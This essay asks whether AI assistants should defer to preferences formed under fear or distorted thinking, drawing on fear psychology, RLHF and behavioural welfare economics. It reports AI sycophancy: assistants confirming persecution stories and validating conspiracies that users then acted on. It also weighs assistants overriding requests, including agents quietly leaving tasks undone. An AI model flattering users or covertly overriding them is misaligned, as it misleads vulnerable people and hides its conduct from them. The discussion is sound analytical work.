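# Should AI systems defer to preferences formed under fear or cognitive distortion?

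## The question and the three cases used to test it

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks on request, and developers train it largely to do what people want. This works well when people want roughly what they would want on a calmer day. But many people turn to an assistant while they are afraid, or in the grip of a cognitive distortion, the term in cognitive therapy for a recurrent error of thought such as treating the worst outcome as the likely one. They form preferences in that state and ask the assistant to act on them. (A preference here is a person's ranking of one option above another, whether it shows in a choice, in words or only in the mind.)

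Whether to defer to such preferences is an old problem in other fields. Economists face it when they ask whether a choice shows what is good for the chooser, and doctors and judges when a terrified patient refuses an operation. AI assistants now face it on a large scale. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude and found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300. The figure gives some idea of how often people turn to an assistant in their worst moments, though vulnerability is not the same as fear.

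### Three frightened users

A traveller who has spent the evening watching news of a plane crash asks an assistant to cancel Friday's flight and plan a thousand-mile drive instead. If he thinks driving is safer, he is wrong. In the United States in 2023, air passengers died at a rate of 0.003 per 100 million passenger miles, compared with 0.53 for car and truck passengers, according to USAFacts' *Is flying safer than driving?* The death rate per mile was nearly 180 times higher on the road. At these average rates, the risk of dying on a thousand-mile trip is about one in 190,000 by road and one in 33 million by air.

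The second user has health anxiety, a persistent fear of serious illness, and is asking for the tenth time today whether a symptom is harmless. This user wants only reassurance. In a similar test scenario from *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), a teacher who has found a lump near her collarbone and already has an appointment asks only for reassurance, which "helps for maybe twelve minutes". *Can I Trust My Body?* (Pan, Hui and Prpa, 2026) documents a real example, covering three years in which Pan, who lives with panic disorder, used ChatGPT for help with panic. In one episode he took more than 30 blood-pressure readings in half an hour and kept asking the chatbot what the numbers meant.

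The third user is a woman afraid of a violent former partner. She wants help hiding her whereabouts, such as finding out which of her apps share her location and how to keep a new address private. She may well be more frightened than the other two users, and her fear is accurate.

An assistant has no easy way of knowing that. In some of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, the assistant endorsed elaborate stories of persecution with replies such as "CONFIRMED". They also found users who adopted conspiracy theories that the assistant had validated and then acted on them. A person who wrongly believes that someone is following them could send an opening message much like this woman's.

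### Mistake, benefit and authority

In all three cases, it helps to ask whether the preference is mistaken, whether satisfying it would be good for the person, and who has the authority to decide. People tend to treat these as one question, but the answers differ. Asking these questions helps more than asking how upset the user is, because strong fear can be a correct response to the facts, as it is for the woman in hiding.

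The traveller's preference looks mistaken, at least if he wants to arrive safely. If he wants to avoid four hours of terror on a plane, the accident figures are not evidence against his preference, because he may well be right about how he will feel. The user with health anxiety makes no obvious mistake either. The symptom may well be harmless, and reassurance does bring temporary relief.

The relief may not do the user any good. People overcome this kind of fear by staying with the uncertainty long enough to find out that the catastrophe does not come. In *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026) describe the clinical worry that reassurance ends the uncertainty too early. Relatives eventually tire of giving reassurance and clinicians limit it, but a user can keep asking a chatbot the same question until the answer fits the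 doubt exactly. The mechanism is plausible, but Zaboski and colleagues acknowledge that no study has yet tested whether reassurance from an AI interferes with learning in this way. The effect of looking things up also seems to depend on the person. *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025) cites a study by Doherty-Torstrick and colleagues in which people with high health anxiety felt more anxious after checking symptoms online, while people with low health anxiety felt relieved. Even an accurate answer could therefore make some users more anxious.

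Cancelling endangers the traveller only if he drives instead. *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) points out that Spaniards avoided trains after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, but car travel and fatal accidents did not increase. A traveller who stays at home and joins his meeting by video has given in to the same fear but loses very little. Even driving adds only a few chances in a million of dying, which he might reasonably accept to be spared the dread.

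Authority does not follow from the answers to the other two questions. An adult may drive a thousand miles instead of flying, even for a bad reason. An assistant that knows the accident rates can tell him about them, but it has no right to make him fly. The user who asks for reassurance a tenth time is entitled to ask, but it is much less clear that the assistant has a duty to keep answering in the same way when its answers may be making the problem worse. The woman in hiding is entitled to the assistant's help because she is right about the danger, hiding is good for her, and the decision is hers. An assistant that treated her fear as a symptom would be wrong on all three points, and she could be harmed as a result.

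### Honour, question, override

An assistant can respond to a preference in three broad ways. It can *honour* the preference by acting on it as stated. It can *question* it by testing it with the user, by giving information, asking something or suggesting a delay. It can *override* it by acting against it or refusing to act on it, however politely. If the assistant declines to plan the drive, it has overridden the traveller's preference, even though he can still plan the drive himself.

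Real conversations move between these responses. In the blood-pressure episode, ChatGPT began by honouring Pan's request, telling him that a single reading did not by itself establish an emergency. After he measured again, its next reply still addressed the risk but also began to question him, asking why he was measuring again. When he reported that the reading had "finally" come down, the chatbot asked him to stop checking. After he mentioned the 30-odd measurements, it asked again and told him to follow his doctor's advice on when to measure in future. By then it was close to overriding him, though it had no means of stopping him. The excerpt that Pan and colleagues analyse ends with the chatbot's proposal, so it does not show whether he stopped measuring.

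When a chatbot can only talk, each of these responses is text that the user still has to act on, which gives some protection, but not much. Sharma and colleagues found users who had sent messages drafted by an assistant and later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". Agents, which are assistants that can book, pay or send messages themselves, leave the user with less to do between wanting something and getting it. OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, can make travel arrangements, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. They can also start a refund request once the user approves, as OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* explains, and have been available worldwide to ChatGPT Plus subscribers since December 2026.

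In November 2026 OpenAI also gave these agents a way to pay, at first only for Pro subscribers in the United States. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the user reviews the items, sees the total, picks a card and approves the purchase with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI aims to give agents more control over time. The scan protects well against thieves but does nothing for a user who is panicking, because it only confirms the user's identity.

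If an agent honours the traveller's request, his seat is gone, and he may not get it back easily. United Airlines has banned AI agents from booking flights for travellers, saying they pose security risks and could violate federal rules (CBS News, *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*). If his agent gives up a United seat at midnight and he changes his mind at breakfast, he will have to rebook it himself at whatever the fare is by then. Questioning a request can also do harm. A night's delay matters little to the traveller, but if the woman in hiding asks an agent to switch off location sharing on her accounts and it waits until morning to check that she still means it, she is exposed all night. An agent can also override someone without their noticing, by leaving a task undone, whereas a chatbot's refusal is visible on the screen.

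### What an assistant could be aligned with

The choice of response depends on the more general question of what the assistant is supposed to serve. Researchers call the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values *alignment*, but "values" can mean several things. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates six possible targets and asks in passing what an agent should do if its user lacks important information or reasons badly. Here are the six, applied to the traveller.

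| Target | The assistant does... | For the traveller |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what he tells it to do, taken literally | It cancels the flight and plans the drive. |
| Expressed intentions | what he means by the instruction | It does the same, but also moves the hotel booking and warns him that he will miss Friday's meeting. |
| Revealed preferences | what his behaviour shows he prefers | Years of flying point one way and tonight's request points the other. |
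| Informed preferences | what he would want if he were rational and informed | It probably keeps the flight, if arriving alive is what he cares about. |
| Interests | what is objectively best for him | It weighs a small added risk of death against hours of dread. |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines this | It depends on the principles. If they put his freedom first, it gives him the figures and then does as he says. |

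Revealed preferences need the most attention, because people's choices are the easiest evidence to collect and economists have long worked with them. Gabriel's practical objections begin with the problem that many goals fit any given behaviour. A cancelled flight is consistent with a fear of crashing, a hatred of airports or a wish to see the countryside. To pick one, a developer has to assume something about how rational the traveller is, which is the very thing in doubt. Behaviour also gives little evidence about situations people seldom face, such as emergencies. The woman in hiding may never have had to disappear before, so her past choices may not show what she wants now.

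His other objections are moral. Gabriel sees no clear reason why people's behaviour should have authority over what an AI ought to do, since it is at best a weak proxy for happiness or autonomy. People choose things that harm them because they are ignorant or addicted, give the future too little weight, or want to hurt themselves. They also have preferences about other people, some of them malicious. The violent former partner's revealed preferences may include finding her. Finally, preferences adapt to circumstances, a point Gabriel takes from the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people who have had few opportunities can become reconciled to having little. Someone who has spent years placating a violent man may ask an assistant for much less protection than she needs.

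The later targets avoid some of these problems but have others. Using informed preferences requires someone to decide which corrections to apply, and a well-informed person can still want something self-destructive. Using interests doesn't settle how to weigh one person's good against another's claims. Gabriel favours principles that combine some direction by the user with limits on what the assistant may do, and he thinks the hard part is finding a fair way for people who disagree to choose those principles. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reaches a related view through a critique of preferences as such. It proposes that an assistant should meet the standards of its role, meaning what a good assistant does, and that the people affected should agree on those standards.

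### How assistants learn from human feedback

Current training falls somewhere between these targets. A developer first trains a language model on a huge body of text and then adjusts it to be useful, historically mainly with human feedback. People compare two answers and pick the better one, or users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a reply. The developer uses these judgments to train a second model, the preference model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The preference model then scores the assistant's answers, and training uses the scores as a reward, adjusting the assistant towards answers that score higher. This allows a limited number of human judgments to influence a very large number of replies.

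Turning choices into scores requires an assumption about how choices come about. The most common one, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, is that people are *noisily rational*: they usually pick the option with the higher value to them, and slip more often when the values are close. For two answers A and B with values U(A) and U(B), the assumption gives

P(person picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[U(A) − U(B)]))

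where β measures how reliable the person is. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and as β grows the person almost always picks the better answer. With β = 1 and a gap of one unit, A wins about 73% of the time. Training runs this in reverse, from the observed choices to the values that would best explain them. The formula leaves room for random slips. It has no term for errors that all lean the same way, so if frightened people consistently pick the soothing answer over the accurate one, the preference model will give soothing answers a higher value.

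Timing makes this worse because most preference data capture short-term preferences, as Sharma and colleagues note, and users usually rate a reply just after reading it. The teacher with the lump would rate her reassurance during the twelve minutes when it works. Researchers have linked human feedback to *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. In Anthropic's data, users gave higher-than-average approval to conversations with the potential to distort their beliefs or values.

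Human feedback is still central to training, but developers now also write documents describing how the assistant should behave, known as model specifications or constitutions, and generate training examples from them. Such a document could in principle tell an assistant not to reassure the same person ten times in a day. But Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that general principles seldom settle how they should be applied, citing findings that in a substantial share of preference-labelling data the principles either conflict or favour neither answer. For example, kindness, honesty and respect for the user's wishes all bear on the tenth request for reassurance, and a developer could endorse all three without having decided what the assistant should say.

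## How fear and distorted thinking change what people want

Errors in the same direction damage a preference model most, so it matters whether fear produces them. It sometimes does, but fear can change what people want in at least five ways, and some involve no mistake. Any of the following could explain why the traveller wants to cancel his flight.

| Effect of fear | Example | Is it an error? |
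|---|---|---|
| It raises the estimated chance of harm | After an evening of crash coverage, he thinks one flight in a thousand goes down. | Yes, if the estimate is now further from the truth |
| It makes him insensitive to probability | He knows a crash is very unlikely, but would cancel just as readily if it were ten times less likely. | Usually |
| It narrows his attention and shortens his horizon | He thinks about take-off and forgets about two days at the wheel. | Only if what he overlooks would change his mind |
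| It makes him mispredict how he will feel | He is sure he would be terrified for all four hours. | Yes, if he would in fact calm down after take-off |
| It is unpleasant in itself | He cancels so that he can sleep tonight. | No |

Several of these can happen at once, and his message to the assistant may be the same in every case.

### Higher estimates of risk

The best-known experiments on fear and risk are by the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner. In *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), they argued that fear and anger, although both unpleasant, push judgments of risk in opposite directions. Fear comes with a sense that events are uncertain and out of one's control, while anger comes with a sense of certainty and control. People carry these impressions into other judgments.

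In the first study, 75 students answered questionnaires about how fearful and angry they generally were, then chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme had a certain result and the other was a gamble. The more fearful students tended to prefer the certain result. In the second study, 601 students compared their own chances of events such as a heart attack or a wealthy marriage with those of their peers. Fearful students were more pessimistic and angry ones more optimistic. In the third study, with 118 students, the gap between the fearful and the angry was widest for events where it was unclear how much control a person has. Only the fourth study deliberately made people afraid or angry, and the pattern was the same.

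The findings about estimates have held up better than those about choices. Lu, Efendic and Feldman repeated the first three studies with 780 American online workers in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments* (2025). More fearful people were again more pessimistic, with a correlation of −0.39 between fear and optimism. But fear did not predict whether people chose the gamble (correlation −0.03). Lu and colleagues did not repeat the fourth study, which is the best evidence that fear causes the pessimism. They also measured how fearful people are in general, so their results are limited evidence about someone who is currently panicking.

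Other research has found that fear has a modest effect on choices. *The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) combined 68 samples with 9,544 participants and found an average correlation of 0.22 between fear and caution, measured as either less risk-taking or higher estimates of risk. That explains about 5% of the variation between people. The average effect was 0.33 in studies of people with clinical anxiety and 0.15 in experiments that induced fear. It was also larger when participants could win or lose something tangible, which may be why Lu and colleagues found no effect when they asked about a hypothetical choice affecting 600,000 strangers.

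The results vary a lot, and Wake and colleagues cite some that show the opposite. In one set of experiments with real payoffs, frightened participants took fewer risks than angry ones in lotteries, but more when the risk depended on what another person would do. *The influence of incidental emotions on decision-making under risk and uncertainty* (2022), which pooled 28 experiments, also found effects that only partly matched Lerner and Keltner's theory. An assistant can't conclude from a user's fear alone that the user is being too cautious.

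A pessimistic estimate isn't necessarily wrong, either. On average, participants in the replication thought bad events were less likely to happen to them than to other people of their age and sex. This is probably too optimistic, so the fearful participants may have been more accurate.

Researchers can show that fear leads to error only if they can check the size of the risk, as they could in the months after the attacks of September 11, 2001. That November, researchers surveyed a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans. According to *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, fear raised people's estimates of risk and made them plan more precautions, while anger did the opposite. This held for both the emotions people already had and those the researchers induced. The survey supports Lerner and Keltner's fourth study, though Lerner worked on both.

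Participants greatly overestimated the risk of terrorism. They gave themselves a 20% chance of being directly affected by an attack within a year, and the average American 48%, according to The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003). These figures contradict each other, because the participants were a cross-section of average Americans. Even 20% would have meant more than 50 million people directly affected. Still, the fear was selective. In *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center*, Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003) found that living within 100 miles of the World Trade Center affected how people judged terror risks but not how they judged routine ones such as violent crime.

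### Deaths on the road after September 2001

Many Americans stopped flying after the September 11 attacks, and some drove instead. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared fatal road crashes in the last three months of 2001 with those in the same months of the previous five years. He estimated that about 350 people had died because they avoided flying, more than were aboard the four hijacked planes. He later estimated about 1,500 such deaths over a full year.

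Later estimates are mostly higher. Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan estimated about 1,000 extra deaths for the same three months. In 2009 Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon controlled for weather and other influences and estimated 327 extra deaths a month in late 2001, and up to 2,300 in total.

Jenny Su and colleagues doubted the explanation. They found no unusual increase in driving nationwide. Fatal crashes and citations for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs had both risen in the Northeast, which suggests that stress was making people drive worse. In 2012 Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer answered with state figures showing that driving had increased most near New York and where there were plenty of highways, and that deaths had risen along with it. Both explanations could be partly right.

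Even if the highest estimate is right, some of these drivers may not have made a mistake. The added risk on any one trip was tiny, and some people may have driven because flying had become slow and unpleasant. But driving was the wrong choice for anyone who did it to be safer, and across millions of trips this kind of error leads to deaths. A widely used assistant that simply honoured requests based on such errors could have a similar effect.

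### Neglect of probability

In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that when a risk triggers strong emotions, people tend to disregard how unlikely the harm is, even if they know the odds. His evidence includes experiments on electric shocks.

In the best known of these, from Rottenstreich and Hsee's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), participants imagined facing some chance of a short, painful but harmless shock and said how much they would pay to avoid it. The median was $7 for a 1% chance and $10 for a 99% chance. For the same chances of losing $20, the medians were $1 and $18. If avoiding a near-certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of one should be worth about ten cents, so $7 is some 70 times too much.

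In another of their experiments, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When the prize was certain, 35% chose the kiss. When they had only a 1% chance of getting whichever prize they chose, 70% did. This result did not replicate in a later study of 7,218 people, where 51% chose the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely, a small difference in the opposite direction. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in a database of replications, lists this study as the only attempt to replicate the result. The study did not test the electric shocks, which are more relevant to fear.

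Other experiments with unpleasant outcomes have produced conflicting results. *A shocking experiment* used real shocks and found that people weighed probabilities much as they do with money. In *Money does not stink*, participants gambled with real bad smells and with the sums of money they would have paid to avoid them, and they were less sensitive to probability with the smells. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) found that people asked for about as much money to accept a 1% chance of a shock as to accept a certain shock. Participants also offered no more money to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in water when the risk was ten times larger. The arsenic result is weaker evidence about fear, because few people can intuitively grasp the difference between two very small risks even when they are calm.

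People may also have paid some of the $7 for peace of mind, because waiting for a shock is unpleasant however likely the shock is. In a 1975 experiment by Elliott, people's heart rates while they waited were the same whether the chance of a shock was 50% or 100%. Someone who pays to avoid that feeling may know the odds perfectly well.

### Narrowed attention and the hot-cold empathy gap

Fear also affects what people notice. In 2007 Yair Bar-Haim and colleagues combined 172 studies and found that anxious people pay moderately more attention to threatening words and pictures than other people do. This can be useful in an emergency, when there is little time to think about anything else, but it becomes a problem when a person has time to consider the alternatives and doesn't. There is less evidence that fear makes people care less about the future, since much of the research concerns stress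 in general or cravings.

People are also poor at predicting what they will want in a different emotional state. The economist George Loewenstein calls this the *hot-cold empathy gap*. People in a "hot" state, such as hunger, pain or fear, underestimate how much their wishes depend on that state and expect those wishes to last. People in a "cold" state underestimate how much such feelings will change their behavior.

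Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen showed this by asking office workers to choose a snack that would arrive a week later, at a time of day when they would probably be hungry. Of those who were hungry when they chose, 78% picked something unhealthy, compared with 56% of those who had recently eaten. Geoffrey Fisher and Antonio Rangel later had people bid real money for food. Hungry people bid too much for food they would eat when full, and full people bid too little for food they would eat when hungry. This supports the idea but doesn't replicate the original experiment.

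The evidence on pain and fear is thinner. Jay Christensen-Szalanski followed 18 women through childbirth. Before labour most wanted to avoid anaesthesia, during active labour they wanted pain relief, and a month after the birth their preferences had moved back. A study this small proves little by itself, but it shows how hard it can be to tell which preference is the real one.

Calm people sometimes misjudge what they would be willing to do. Leaf Van Boven and colleagues found that students overestimated how willing they would be to perform in front of an audience when the performance was hypothetical. Students who had just watched a frightening film clip made more realistic predictions.

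In a series of studies, the psychologist Stanley Rachman found that people with phobias often expect to be more afraid than they turn out to be, and that their predictions improve with experience. So the traveller who expects four hours of terror may be wrong, even if he is right that he will hate take-off.

People may find it hard to learn from such mistakes because they forget what they used to think. In *Evolving Judgments of Terror Risks*, Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues (2005) surveyed the same national sample again a year later. People's estimates of the risk had changed, but they did not recognise the change.

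### Wanting the fear to stop

Fear is so unpleasant that people will give up a good deal to end it. In a 2006 experiment by the neuroscientist Gregory Berns and colleagues, some volunteers knowingly chose a stronger electric shock now over a weaker one later because they disliked the wait so much.

A person can want relief without being wrong about any fact, but still be wrong about how to get it or how long it will last. The traveller who cancels his flight will probably sleep better tonight, but he may find the next flight harder to face.

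### Cognitive distortions

Some people reason in a frightened way for months or years. In the 1960s the psychiatrist Aaron Beck, who founded cognitive therapy, began to describe cognitive distortions in his depressed patients. He and others later applied the idea to anxiety. Four of these distortions matter most here:

- *Catastrophising* means expecting the worst, so that a headache must be a brain tumour.
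- *All-or-nothing thinking* sorts everything into two extremes. A flight is either perfectly safe or a death trap.
- *Overgeneralisation* draws a broad rule from one or two events, for example that planes are no longer safe because one has crashed.
- *Selective abstraction* means fixing on one detail and ignoring the rest, as when someone takes thirty blood-pressure readings and believes only the highest.

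The evidence linking catastrophising to anxiety is good. In 1983 Gillian Butler and Andrew Mathews found that anxious patients were more likely than other people to read ambiguous situations as threatening, and that they rated bad events as more likely and more harmful. David Clark and colleagues later found that people with panic disorder are especially likely to mistake harmless bodily sensations for signs of immediate disaster. There is also some evidence that threatening interpretations cause anxiety. When Mathews and Bundy Mackintosh trained volunteers to give ambiguous stories a threatening ending, the volunteers became more anxious.

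Some of the evidence on all-or-nothing thinking comes from how people write. Mohammed Al-Mosaiwi and Tom Johnstone (2018) studied 63 internet forums and found that members of anxiety and depression forums used words such as "always" and "completely" more often than members of other forums. Research on overgeneralisation and selective abstraction has dealt more with depression.

These are patterns in groups, so they don't show that a particular thought is false. In *When AI Colludes*, the psychiatrist Hina Tahseen (2026) points out that Beck's model is a framework for psychotherapy, not a general theory of how people think. Tahseen also describes how clinicians check what a patient tells them against their own observations, other people's accounts and the usual course of an illness. An assistant usually has only the user's messages, so it could easily mistake the woman in hiding for someone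 who is catastrophising.

### When fear is right

Philosophers call fear *fitting* when its object really is dangerous. Fitting fear can be painful or disruptive, but it is not a mistake, and it can reflect knowledge that the person finds hard to put into words. A woman who has lived with a violent man may recognise danger in a tone of voice or a change in his routine that would mean nothing to anyone else.

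In 2000, Arlene Weisz, Richard Tolman and Daniel Saunders analysed data on 177 survivors of domestic violence. The women's own predictions of violence were strongly associated with whether they suffered severe violence in the four months after their partner's trial. Adding these predictions to known risk factors made the forecast more accurate. But the absence of fear is much less informative. Jacquelyn Campbell and colleagues found that only about half of the women whose partners killed them or tried to had recognised how much danger they were in.

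Fear can also make sense when the danger is unlikely. The evolutionary psychiatrist Randolph Nesse compares it to a smoke detector, which is useful because it goes off too easily. If running away costs C, and staying when the threat is real costs L, it pays to run whenever the probability p of a real threat satisfies

p × L > C

In Nesse's example, fleeing from a possible predator uses 200 calories, and being caught is as bad as losing 20,000. Fleeing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a predator is above 1%, even though nearly all alarms at that level will be false. The same reasoning applies to the woman in hiding. She loses very little by switching off location sharing, so she would be right to do it even if her former partner probably wasn't looking for her.

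Gigerenzer argues more generally against calling such responses biases. On his view, known as *ecological rationality*, whether a rule of thumb is good depends on the environment where people use it. Simple rules that ignore some information can do better than complicated calculations when information is scarce. He suggests that people may dread events that kill many at once because such a loss could threaten everyone's survival in the small groups in which humans evolved.

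This explains why a fear exists, but it is a weaker justification for acting on that fear today. The traveller does not live in a small band, and staying off planes does not protect his group. His environment also now includes chatbots. Liu (2025), in *Bounded Minds, Generative Machines*, accepts that mental shortcuts are adaptive but argues that a chatbot's fluent, confident answers can turn them into a source of error. For instance, one vivid story in a reply can influence a person more than the statistics do.

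The psychologist Paul Slovic defends lay people's fears on different grounds. In his research, experts' ratings of risk followed the number of deaths fairly closely, but lay people's did not. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. Mistakes about the death toll don't fully explain the difference, because lay people's ratings also reflected factors that a death count leaves out: whether a risk was involuntary or beyond their control, whether it could cause a catastrophe, and whether it fell unfairly on some people or on future generations.

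Sunstein replies that much of this apparent wisdom may be probability neglect, in which people picture the worst case without asking how likely it is. The experiments give his reply some support, because what people pay to avoid a dreaded death hardly changes with the odds. Slovic's list explains why they would pay extra, but people who dislike a cancer risk because it is involuntary and dreadful should still dislike a risk ten times as large a good deal more.

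But Sunstein's argument is mainly about law and policy, where unfounded fear can divert public money from larger dangers. It is weaker when applied to people spending their own money or time, and Sunstein accepts that even baseless fear is a real harm. Slovic's argument also has limits when applied to individuals. People can reasonably dislike flying because they have no control over the plane, but that is a poor reason to think driving is safer.

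### The three users again

If the traveller has overestimated the chance of a crash, the accident figures could change his mind. If he already knows them, he may be giving too little weight to the probability, or he may want to be rid of the dread. He may also expect the flight to be worse than it would be. An AI system can't tell from his request alone which explanation is right, and some give it more reason to defer to his choice than others.

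The user with health anxiety mainly wants relief. Catastrophising probably keeps the fear going, but this user's clearest error is expecting a tenth answer to bring lasting relief after the reassurance from the first nine wore off.

The woman in hiding has good reason to be afraid, but fear could still narrow her attention. She may think of her own phone and forget the family's shared account or her child's tablet. An assistant can help by going through every device and account with her.

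## When a choice merits deference, according to behavioural welfare economics

Economists have long judged what is good for people by looking at what they choose. This method gives conflicting answers about the traveller, who would choose to fly on an ordinary day but to drive after an evening of crash coverage. *Behavioural welfare economics* tries to keep judging welfare by people's choices while accepting that people make mistakes and contradict themselves. The economist Douglas Bernheim developed one of its most detailed versions, partly with Antonio Rangel, and revised it in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016).

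### Three premises under threat

Bernheim ascribes three premises to standard welfare economics:

1. Each of us is the best judge of our own well-being.
2. Coherent, stable preferences govern our judgments.
3. Those preferences guide our choices, and we choose in order to benefit ourselves.

Together they make welfare easier to judge. To tell whether Norma, who appears in most of Bernheim's examples, is better off with a salad or a sandwich, an economist only has to find out which she would choose.

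*Behavioral Public Economics* (Bernheim and Taubinsky, 2018) explains two ways in which behavioural research threatens these premises. Evidence that people judge badly counts against the first premise. If the traveller thinks one flight in a thousand crashes, he is a poor judge of which journey is better for him. Evidence that choices change with irrelevant circumstances counts against the second or the third. The office workers who picked unhealthier snacks when they were hungry may have had no stable preference about snacks, or they may have had one and failed to act on it. In other studies, the weather on the day affected decisions with no immediate consequences.

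Bernheim gives up the second premise. He suspects that people have no complete ranking of their options, and that they weigh the different sides of their experience only when they have to choose or answer a question. The weights can depend on what is prominent at the time. If Bernheim is right, the traveller may have no settled attitude to flying for an assistant to discover. He would weigh the dread against two days of driving each time he chooses, and the crash coverage would make the dread count for more.

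The first premise still holds in a narrower form. Bernheim defers to people about their own lives because the lives are theirs and because only they have direct access to how those lives feel. These reasons don't depend on stable preferences, but they give us little reason to defer to someone's beliefs about accident rates, which other people can check.

### Direct and indirect judgments

Bernheim therefore separates two kinds of judgment. A *direct judgment* is about what a person wants for its own sake, and an *indirect judgment* is about which option will lead to it.

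Suppose Norma has to choose between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She looked inside both earlier, but now misremembers the yellow box as containing bananas. She likes bananas more than apples, and apples more than pears, so she takes the yellow box and gets the fruit she likes least. Her indirect judgment about the boxes was wrong, even though nothing was wrong with her direct judgment about the fruit.

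Fruit could be a means to an end too, if Norma wants it for the pleasure of eating it. Bernheim accepts this, which makes nearly every purchase an indirect judgment. But if Norma has eaten plenty of apples and pears, she knows what to expect from each, so her choice between two open boxes is correctly informed and still deserves deference.

Bernheim's revised premise is that people are the best arbiters of their own well-being in their direct judgments and in their correctly informed indirect judgments. Their other indirect judgments do not merit deference. An analyst who thinks Norma likes apples too much is only disagreeing with her about what is good, and Bernheim sees no objective reason to prefer the analyst's opinion.

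The traveller must decide whether to fly without seeing what the flight will bring, which is a tiny chance of dying, some hours of fear and a punctual arrival at Friday's meeting. It is for him to judge how much the fear matters compared with the meeting, but the chance of dying is a matter of fact, and he can be wrong about it.

Bernheim also explains why he starts from choices rather than from what people say about their happiness. At a party, Norma says wine would make her happier than soda, then chooses soda because she has to drive home. Her choice reflects something she cares about that her answer about happiness left out. Similarly, people with colostomies report being about as happy as anyone else, yet many would pay a lot to have the operation reversed. Bernheim still uses such reports, but as evidence of what people would choose if they understood their options. On this view, a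 user's instruction to cancel a flight is better evidence of the user's welfare than a thumbs-up, provided the user has the facts right.

### Defining a mistake without "true preferences"

Defining a mistake as a choice that goes against a person's true preferences is circular, because economists usually infer those preferences from the choices they think are not mistaken. The definition is also useless if true preferences do not exist.

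Bernheim's way out starts from an example he and Rangel used. American visitors to London sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that the traffic comes from the right. Anyone who pulls one of them back from a bus can expect thanks. To explain why this is a mistake, Bernheim requires two things:

- The person has misread the options or their consequences, in a way that conflicts with information available to them. He calls this *characterization failure*.
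- The person would choose another of the available options in a setting where they did not misread them.

The second condition is necessary because people can make the right choice for the wrong reason. If Norma had liked pears more than apples, the yellow box would have been the better choice even without any bananas in it.

Regret alone does not show that a choice was a mistake. If Norma opens the yellow box and says she would have been happier with apples, she may just have changed her mind. But if she says she forgot about the pears, she has identified the error herself.

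Bernheim's closest parallel to the traveller is Norma, who will pay up to $60 for a ticket worth $100 if she passes a physics test and nothing if she fails. Nobody knows her real chance of passing, so nobody can say directly whether $60 is too little. But an analyst can ask her what share of her science tests she has passed in the last three years. She says 70%, but the records show 90%. When reminded of the correct figure, she will pay up to $80. If further questions turn up no other errors, the analyst should defer to the $80 answer rather than the $60 one. Had she turned the ticket down at $70, her faulty memory would have cost her $10.

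An assistant could similarly ask the traveller how often he thinks airliners crash, correct him if he is badly wrong, and ask again whether he wants to cancel. If his choice changes, the first one probably rested on a false belief. The assistant doesn't need a theory of how fear works or an opinion about how much he should mind flying.

The assistant does need to be careful about how it persuades the traveller. Bernheim describes an experiment that he, Ambuehl and Lusardi ran on teaching people about compound interest. They offered the same investment in two forms, for example as $10 growing by 6% a day for 15 days and as $24 paid after 15 days. Someone who values the two differently and also fails a test on compound interest has probably misunderstood the compound-interest version. The lesson improved people's knowledge and shifted their valuations in the right direction, but it did not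 make them better off overall, because they had responded to its motivational rhetoric and raised their valuations indiscriminately. Similarly, a rousing speech about the joy of flying might get the traveller onto the plane without improving his grasp of the risk.

### The two steps

Bernheim's method is to first identify the choices that merit deference, which he calls the *welfare-relevant domain*, and then rank options using only those choices.

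Both steps rely on the idea of a *decision frame*, a condition that affects a choice without affecting how good the outcome is for the chooser. The order of names on a ballot is an example. C(X, f) is what the person chooses from the set of available options X in frame f. If C(X, f) changes when only f changes, the person's choices conflict.

Some economists deal with such conflicts by modelling the errors and reconstructing what the person would have preferred without them, an approach known as *preference purification*. Bernheim allows this where the evidence for the model is good, but his own second step can live with conflict. It uses the *unambiguous choice relation*, written P\*:

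x P\* y if and only if, for every (X, f) in the welfare-relevant domain where both x and y are available, y is not in C(X, f).

x ranks above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. If someone sometimes picks x over y and sometimes y over x, neither ranks above the other. Bernheim gives the example of a man with two football tickets. The lowest price he would accept for them varies between $50 and $60, depending on the frame. Using the tickets is worth at least $50 and at most $60 to him, and his choices don't support a more precise estimate.

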